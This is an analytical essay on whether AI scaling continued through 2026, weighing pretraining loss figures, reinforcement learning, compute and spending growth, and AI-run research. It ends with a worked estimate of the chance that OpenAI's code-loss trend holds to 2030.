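Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2040, and a 30 percent chance that the sceptic was right. Although 2040 is still far off, it is already possible to check whether improvement continued until the end of 2026 and which techniques were responsible.

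### What happened to the candidates

| Technique named in 2023 | Use by late 2026 | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and self-play | All leading laboratories | Large, but hard to separate from test-time compute |
| Training on written-out reasoning | Standard | Part of the same gain |
| Synthetic data | Widespread | No public measurement at large scale |
| Images, audio and video | Widespread | Models can handle these media; the effect on reasoning is unclear |
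| Repeated passes over the same text | Limited | Dozens of passes do worse than more text of lower quality |
| Curriculum learning | No clear public record | Unknown |
| Mixture-of-experts and faster attention | Standard in large models | Some saving in computing power; larger training runs became practical |
| Better chips | Universal | More computing power per dollar |
| A new architecture | Mostly in mixed designs | Has not displaced the incumbent |

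Six of the nine techniques are in wide use, a far better record than drugs entering human trials have. But developers were already using better chips, mixture-of-experts and images in 2023, so these were not strictly candidates. Three of the other six succeeded. The techniques were also much cheaper to test than drugs, and developers could combine most of them in one model, as battery makers combined improvements to the lithium-ion cell.

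*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the best public measurement of pretraining techniques. Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, then compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they may have cut it about 44-fold.

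Better data here meant wider scrapes of the web and better filtering. Neither side of the 2023 debate listed filtering as a candidate, although the believer complained that most web text was irrelevant e-commerce junk. Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. They also think better recipes helped mostly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, an effect that an experiment on small models can't show.

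The predicted data shortage has not stopped pretraining. Patel and Han report that the leading models train on up to 100 times as many tokens for their size as the 2022 ratio recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers would be unlikely to do that if they were very short of text, though some of those tokens are probably synthetic or repeated. How much synthetic data has helped is still unknown, and Patel and Han did not test it. They note that if synthetic data can't expand the supply of useful text, the main source of pretraining gains will eventually run out.

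The sceptic's 100,000-fold figure also depended on the 10³⁵ target, which was far too high. By 2026 OpenAI's models were producing important new results in mathematics, although no public estimate puts any training run at even a millionth of 10³⁵ operations. The sceptic had calculated the gain needed for one distant ability and treated it as the gain needed for any further progress.

### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

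The believer argued that reinforcement learning needed a model good enough to succeed occasionally. Under the formula for a list of candidates, a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success to learn from in 100 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 1 percent chance of doing so in the same 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore became far more useful once pretraining had produced models like GPT-4.

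Many kinds of self-play assume that a model judges answers better than it produces them. Training on mathematics and programming doesn't need that assumption, because a computer can check a final answer or run a test on the code. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, OpenAI's previous model solved 12 percent of the problems, and the full o1 model solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. More test-time compute alone raised o1's score to 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93 percent when it picked the best of 1,000.

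In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar result in more detail. It started from a pretrained model and rewarded correct answers, without showing the model human examples of reasoning. The model's score on the same exam rose from about 16 to 71 percent. This looks like the demonstration the sceptic had asked for.

The sceptic can still cite a result that researchers at Tsinghua University reported later in 2025. Given many attempts at each problem, the original pretrained models eventually solved at least as many problems as the versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The training made the right answer more likely, but in these tests it did not enable the models to solve new problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes a partly compatible view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he describes the various other methods as mostly harnessing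 intelligence that comes from pretraining. So the sceptic may have been partly right about the mechanism but was wrong about the forecast, because bringing out a model's latent abilities turned out to be very useful.

Its value shows in broad measures of ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the top score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months. For models released in 2025, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about three and a half months.

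Epoch AI points out that reinforcement learning, test-time compute and written-out reasoning all spread within a few months of one another, so nobody can say how much of this gain came from each. Epoch also found no acceleration on one benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not been focusing their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind.

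The dates also suggest that a technique, rather than the general growth of the industry, caused the change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates Epoch's index by company. The 2024 speed-up was in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. If so, the technique doubled each company's pace once, and a forecaster shouldn't expect it to do so again.

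In 2001, chip makers had not listed the technique they used for the next generation of chips. People debating AI scaling in 2023 did better, since their most prominent candidate was reinforcement learning, but they didn't list test-time compute, which produced part of the gain.

### The slowdown reported in 2024

Two months after o1-preview came out, several news outlets reported that larger models were no longer bringing the expected gains. The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI later released as GPT-4.5, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In December he told a conference that the field had "but one internet", which was the sceptic's argument about data.

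Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the reports that month in a comment that Willison (2024) quotes. He accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but argued that scaling was continuing if one also counted the computing power a model used after training. Clark had a commercial interest in making this argument, but Epoch's index supports the claim that overall progress had not slowed.

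OpenAI's own figures later confirmed that its pretraining had stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Only GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a clearly lower loss. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (all training after pretraining) and the switch to reasoning models.

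Epoch AI argues that the stall happened because laboratories had limited computing power for training and put it where the returns were highest. Post-training had used only a small share of that power, so scaling it up brought huge gains with little extra, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), another pseudonymous writer, offers a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed. Both could be true. Neither explanation involves a shortage of data, and what happened to the loss in 2026 makes a shortage an unlikely cause.

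### The loss record to November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on code from the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

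Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which used these data to fit two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the slower rate, it would have fallen by about 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and the turning point. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, so almost all the progress of the slow period came at its beginning.

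gw thinks that the sharp fall in 2026 has a mundane explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the pretrained model that the company finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of ideas and used computing power that it had accumulated in the meantime. The sevenfold figure would then compare a bad patch with the recovery from it. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model in 2026, the loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year on average. That is about twice METR's slow rate and less than a third of its fast one. The two readings agree about the past but give different forecasts, because a backlog runs out.

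The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that the test data is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Raschka mentions that developers still have to work out how much code to include in the training mix. A model trained on more code would do better on a test made of code without necessarily improving at everything else. Raschka also wants to see the loss plotted against computing power, since a plot against dates can't show whether the old scaling laws still hold.

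A second company, Anthropic, has since released a comparable loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026) published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of loss failing to reflect ability. A model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss, because it gives some correct tokens zero probability, yet it could still be extremely capable.

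### More money and a different measure

The believer was right that models would keep improving, but techniques were only part of the reason. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold rise in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $150 billion on equipment and buildings in 2023 and roughly $400 billion in 2025, with much of the increase going to AI. Chip makers also kept their trend going by spending far more on research for each doubling. The believer did at least consider spending and argue that it had plenty of room to grow, a question the 2001 lithography lists left out.

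Whether the December 2023 forecast was right also depends on the measure. On Epoch's capability index, it was right throughout, and progress sped up. On OpenAI's pretraining loss, the measure closest to what people then meant by scaling, it would have looked wrong for about two years before proving right in 2026. The believer listed post-training methods alongside larger models, so it is fair to count gains from those methods. Someone who had predicted only that larger pretraining runs would keep producing gains should count that prediction as wrong for 2024 and 2025.

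A forecaster could have correctly predicted continued progress without any list, by extending the capability index at its 2022–2024 rate. The predicted pace would have been only a little over half the actual one. The list contained the technique that probably caused the speed-up, but the believer didn't say when it would arrive or how large the gain would be.

### Rival architectures

The established design is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. In a standard transformer, attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The best-known alternatives are state-space models, which keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length. Mamba, the most prominent, appeared in the same month as Patel's debate.

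The sceptic had doubted that a new architecture could solve the data problem, because it would need a bigger jump in data efficiency than the one from LSTMs, a type of network from the 1990s, to transformers. No such jump has happened, and developers have instead built hybrids. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with a smaller number of attention layers, mainly to reduce the computation needed for long texts. In Magic's comparison, the largest of them had a loss of 0.203 bits per byte on private code, against 0.202 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model that relies on attention. The hybrid did better on unseen mathematics problems, with a loss of 0.619 against 0.678. It is therefore a serious competitor to transformers, but it still uses some attention layers.

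Diffusion language models change text generation more radically. They draft a whole passage at once and refine it over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. Google demonstrated one in 2025, and the start-up Inception sells another, mainly for its speed. Many diffusion language models still use a transformer. The leading American laboratories don't publish their designs, so a forecaster can't rule out larger changes in their models, but the strongest models with published designs all still use attention.

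## Estimating the odds for AI scaling from here

Nobody in the 2023 debate specified a quantity, a rate and a date. A forecaster starting in December 2026 can specify all three before looking at any candidate techniques.

### A claim that someone could check

The length of the tasks that AI can finish is the best-known measure, but it would be hard to use in 2030. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length doubled every 196 days from 2019 on, or every 89 days counting only models since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person about five hours and 20 minutes. By the end of 2030, the best model would finish tasks that take a person about two working years if the slower rate held, or about 5,700 working years if the faster rate did.

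METR's test can't distinguish between those futures. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, METR timed people on five of those 31, and the newest models already failed few of them in January. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities were getting harder to measure. The faster rate may also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that it came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in computing power, which would put progress less than a year ahead of the older trend in total.

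Pretraining loss is easier to check, because a company can test every model on the same text. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's best loss on its own code was about 0.91, with GPT-4. By November 2026, an unreleased model had reached 0.732, according to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The loss therefore fell about 7.3 percent a year. The claim to judge is that OpenAI's loss on this test will keep falling at least that fast, reaching 0.54 or lower by the end of 2030.

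A constant percentage decline is the fairer way to extend the trend, because under the old scaling laws it corresponds to steady growth in computing power. The straight line that Cotra and Denain fitted to 2026 alone would reach zero in mid-2031, which is impossible because no model can predict every token of new code with certainty.

Loss is an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. AI could keep improving quickly even if this claim fails, so the odds below apply to pretraining, not to AI progress in general.

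### How much improvement the claim needs

It helps to measure all progress in effective computing power, which is the computing power of a training run multiplied by any gain in efficiency. A technique that halves the computing power needed to reach a given loss then counts as a doubling.

In two of the three steps Magic published, each tenfold rise in computing power cut the loss by 9 or 10 percent. If OpenAI's models behave the same way, going from 0.732 to 0.54 takes a little over three tenfold increases. That is about 1,300 times the effective computing power in four years, or nearly sixfold a year. If Magic's latest step, a cut of only 4 percent, is the better guide, getting to 0.54 would take between seven and eight tenfold increases, which is out of reach.

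Past growth would be more than enough for the easier case. The largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper, estimates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, which is about 3.3-fold a year. The paper is discussed in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Multiplying the two rates gives 13-fold a year, over twice what the claim needs. It is harder to judge whether either rate can last until 2030.

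### The argument as people make it now

Scott Alexander makes the clearest recent version of the argument from many candidates in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He is responding to people who think that language models can never become artificial general intelligence, and who conclude that artificial general intelligence must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander replies that if scaling ever stops working, there will be "a few months of confusion" while the leading laboratories try the proposals they already have, and then scaling will resume from where it stopped, at the same speed.

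Alexander also estimates how long a new paradigm would take, using the same rule that gave 11 percent for fusion by 2035. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an advance that important within about five years. By the end of 2030, the chance is 31 percent for an advance as important as the transformer and 20 percent for one as important as deep learning. Alexander expects faster progress than this, because there are more researchers than ever and AI will soon add to them.

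Recent AI history partly supports the expectation that another technique will be ready when one stalls. When OpenAI's pretraining stalled, reinforcement learning was available, and rivals copied it within months. AI laboratories can also try an idea in days or weeks, without the new factories that held back lithography. But the pretraining stall lasted about two years, and a trend does not always resume at its old speed. Progress in hard disks did not when heat-assisted recording finally reached them.

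Alexander also says that laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while the current one still works. If so, the proposed replacements are largely untested at the scale where they would be needed. Alexander names none of them in the post, so readers can't check how many there are or how they depend on each other.

OpenAI's version relies on techniques that nobody has found yet. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries, much as it did in mathematics. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 describes this as an avalanche in *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). As evidence, the article cites OpenAI's report that its agents, working without help, completed 23 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46 percent in October.

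Pachocki gives 2027 as the earliest date, so his prediction would not be wrong if nothing happened that year. The prediction is part of a case for limiting AI development, which makes it less suspect than a date given to investors.

### The candidates on the list in 2026

| Candidate | Could it lower pretraining loss? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs on newer chips | Yes | Money, electricity, chips and text |
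| Mixture-of-experts models with more parameters | Yes | Large runs and enough memory to serve the models |
| Better choice and filtering of text | Yes | A supply of useful text |
| Synthetic data | Perhaps | Generated text that teaches a model something new |
| New optimisers and forms of attention | Yes | Gains that survive in large models |
| Hybrids of transformers and state-space models | Perhaps | Gains that survive in large models |
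| More reinforcement learning and test-time compute | No | Tasks with answers a program can check |
| Research by AI agents | Indirectly | Computing power for experiments |
| A successor to language models | It might make the measure obsolete | Unknown |

An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The last row covers ideas such as those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to Alexander, LeCun expects the first general AI to use deep learning but not language models. Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. If either is right, AI could advance while OpenAI's loss on a test of code stopped mattering.

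The claim depends mostly on the first six of the table's nine rows, and those six all rely on computing power, text, or both. Reinforcement learning, the most successful candidate of the past two years, doesn't count towards the claim.

### How often a change to an AI model helps

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested several dozen published changes to the transformer under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped tended to be small changes, such as a different activation function, or to make the model larger or slower. Others that helped had been developed in the same code that Narang's team used, which suggests that some published gains depend on one laboratory's software.

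Three ideas from that list later became common in large language models: gated activation functions, a simpler way of normalising the numbers inside the network, and mixture-of-experts. They make up somewhat under 10 percent of the list, which included only changes that had already looked good enough to publish.

AI agents now keep records that include failed attempts. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to tune a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, or 3 percent. Those 20 also helped a model twice as deep, and together they cut the time needed to reach a fixed standard from 2.02 hours to 1.80. On average, each successful change cut the time by a little over half a percent. Reaching a 1,300-fold gain would take 62 equally productive rounds, and later rounds would almost certainly find less.

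Other public records are less useful. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people and AI agents compete to train a small model as fast as possible. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, a METR note from April 2026, warns that the speedrun's history lists only successful ideas. That history therefore can't give a hit rate. The model also has just 124 million parameters, and the agents may have seen some of the ideas in their training data.

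Gains from separate techniques also often overlap. Forethought reports that the changes separating an early transformer from a modern one would have improved efficiency 3.5-fold if their individual gains had multiplied, but together they improved it only 1.3-fold. Karpathy's 20 changes added up much better, so the amount of overlap evidently varies.

The claim depends more on a few big gains than on hundreds of small ones. Since the transformer in 2017, about two changes may have produced gains of tenfold or more in large training runs. One was the 2022 correction to the ratio of text to parameters. The other was mixture-of-experts, for which published estimates run from twofold to 20-fold. At that rate of two in nine years, the chance of at least one more by the end of 2030 is about 60 percent. Including the transformer would raise this to 75 percent, but starting the count with a famous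 success overstates the rate.

### Gains that appear only in large models

Many improvements to AI models help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. Forethought cites the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM as an example. At about 10¹⁵ operations, a transformer needed a sixth of the computing power an LSTM did to reach the same loss. At about 10¹⁷ it needed a twenty-eighth, and extrapolating to the scale of the original 2017 transformer gives an advantage of about 91-fold.

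Much of the 21,400-fold gain in efficiency depended on growth in computing power. With computing power held at 10¹⁸ operations, the same techniques would have given only a 155-fold gain, doubling efficiency every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the switch to transformers. If growth in computing power slows, growth in efficiency will probably slow with it, so a single obstacle could reduce both factors in the 13-fold calculation.

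Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, thinks the effect on research by AI is small (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). He guesses that companies measure progress by comparing each year's techniques with the previous year's. In his invented example, new techniques look three times as efficient when the company also triples its computing power, and 2.5 times as efficient when it doesn't. That is a modest correction over one year, but the claim here covers four years, during which one technique could gain repeatedly as scale grows. No company has published the figures Davidson asks for.

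Larger models can also make useful techniques easier to find. A tiny gain in a small model is hard to distinguish from noise, but the gain from the same technique may be obvious in a large one. Forethought adds that each new scale could open up techniques that nobody could have found before, so if computing power grows for a long time, the past hit rate might be too low an estimate of the future one.

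### When computing power might stop growing so fast

If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in late 2029. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this was about the largest run feasible by 2030, with electricity and chip supply as the tightest limits. Growth at that rate would therefore reach the limit about a year before the claim's deadline.

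New hardware also takes time to install. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects that Nvidia's next very large system, announced for 2027, will be only partly installed in 2028 and that most of the machines will arrive in 2029.

Money may run short sooner. Spending on equipment and buildings by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft grew about 1.6-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, it would rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $4.6 trillion in 2030, or about 4 percent of current world output. That is possible if AI earns enough to pay for it, but few investors would fund it for long on the promise of future revenue.

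The leading models may not need nearly that much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations each, and many far less. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be at least 2,000 times larger, so a company starting from there could in principle get the whole 1,300-fold gain from computing power alone.

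Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models are equally small. A training run with 2,000 times the computing power would need about 45 times as much text at the ratio DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022, under which text grows with the square root of computing power. How much of that text could be synthetic is still unknown.

A deliberate limit is another obstacle that all the candidates share. Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based on loss, and to cross each one only after they get better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan shares this aim but lists drawbacks of using loss to set the limits. According to 虎嗅网, Pachocki expects another jump in ability at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If the claimed trend holds, OpenAI would pass 0.69 in autumn 2027. A limit at that level would stop the decline in loss about a fifth of the way from 0.732 to 0.54, and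 new techniques would not lower the loss further while the limit held.

### When AI runs the experiments

AI can change the calculation by trying more candidates or by choosing better ones. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

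The main measurement is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI.

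Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026) replotted the public part and thinks it fits a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The later rate is still a speed-up, but a jump from a larger model is ordinary scaling.

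Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. But METR looked only about a year ahead, while the scaling claim covers four, and limits on chips and money would constrain scaling mostly in the later years.

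Trying more techniques helps less than the number of tries suggests. METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by its researcher Thomas Kwa, who starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone probably make each researcher more than twice as productive, which is far less than an eightfold gain. Similarly, if gains follow an exponential distribution, going from 100 tries to 800 raises the expected largest gain from 5.2 to 7.3 times the average.

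Choosing better changes to try would help more. In the same example, doubling the average gain per try would double the expected best gain. Choosing training text is a promising task for AI agents because it has driven most of the measured gains in pretraining. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of this work consists of training models on different data and comparing the results, which an automated researcher could do. The tests still have to be large enough to predict results in a large model. Agents can propose thousands of changes in a day, but a laboratory can run only a few tests at close to full scale.

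### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

Forecasters who know this evidence still disagree widely. Patel, who wrote the 2023 debate, announced a change of view on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics.

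The researcher Ege Erdil expected slower progress in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and put the median date for full automation at 2040. Erdil had argued in earlier writing that research needs computing power for experiments as well as ideas, so automating the ideas speeds it up less than people expect.

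Mathematics is a good test of that disagreement. A computer can check a proof with little compute, and a failed attempt wastes little effort, whereas a new training technique can be confirmed only in a large and expensive run. Patel's inference from mathematics is therefore stronger for changes that show up in small tests than for those that need scale. Erdil's forecast is still compatible with the claim about loss, because steady progress at the 2024–2026 rate would satisfy that claim without any explosion.

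### A worked calculation

The figures below illustrate the method. Most of them are judgements, and only the arithmetic is exact. If *h* is the chance that companies or governments deliberately hold the trend back, *q* the chance that larger runs and routine improvements are enough, *s* the chance that an obstacle blocks every new technique, and *c* the chance of at least one success without such an obstacle, the claim holds with probability

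(1 − h) × [q + (1 − q) × (1 − s) × c]

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power per year | 2-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| Routine growth in efficiency per year | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Total gain by the end of 2030 (about 1,300-fold needed) | 50-fold | 1,260-fold | 39,000-fold |
| Chance that this is enough, *q* | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Chance of an obstacle that blocks all new techniques, *s* | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
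| New techniques tested at large scale in time | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that each one fills the gap | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one success without an obstacle, *c* | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Chance of a deliberate limit, *h* | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Chance that the claim holds** | **0.15** | **0.48** | **0.82** |

In the high column, *q* is only 0.70, even though the gain is 30 times what is required, because Magic's 4 percent step may be the better guide to how loss responds. The middle column's 0.56 is close to the 60 percent from counting large gains since 2017.

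The middle answer, 0.48, is also close to the even chance that simple extrapolation gives. Doubling the number of new techniques in that column, from 20 to 40, raises the claim's chance to 0.55. Removing the risk of a deliberate limit instead raises it to 0.60, and raising *q* from 0.40 to 0.60 raises it to 0.59. A forecaster would learn more from OpenAI's computing budget and the negotiations over limits than from another twenty research papers.

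A broader claim, that AI's abilities will keep improving at their recent pace by any reasonable measure, is more likely to be true. Reinforcement learning, test-time compute and a new paradigm could all contribute to that improvement, and companies could still pursue them under a limit on loss. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised this as a problem with such limits.

### Observations that would change the odds

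OpenAI's next loss figures are the quickest test. On the claimed trend, its best model should reach a loss of about 0.67 by the end of 2027. If the loss stays above 0.70 without any agreed limit, that would support gw's explanation that the fall in 2026 used up a backlog. Anthropic's curve already counts somewhat against that explanation. According to 机器之心, it ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last with a much lower loss. Two companies are less likely than one to have been clearing a backlog at that time.

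Suppose a forecaster thinks the backlog and a lasting faster trend are equally likely. If a loss of 0.67 by the end of 2027 has a 20 percent chance under the backlog and a 70 percent chance under the lasting trend, seeing that loss would raise the probability of a lasting trend from 50 to 78 percent.

Several other observations would help:

- The plot of loss against computing power that Raschka asked for would show whether a tenfold increase still cuts the loss by 9 or 10 percent, or only by 4.
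- Logs of AI-run experiments that include the failures, and repeat the successes in large models, would replace the guesses about hit rates.
- If the four large technology companies spend much less than about $1.1 trillion in 2027, their spending will have fallen below the 2023–2025 trend.
- An assessment like METR's at a second company would show whether the speed-up at Anthropic is typical.
- A binding agreement to stop at a given loss would make the claim very unlikely, however many candidates were still waiting for a test.
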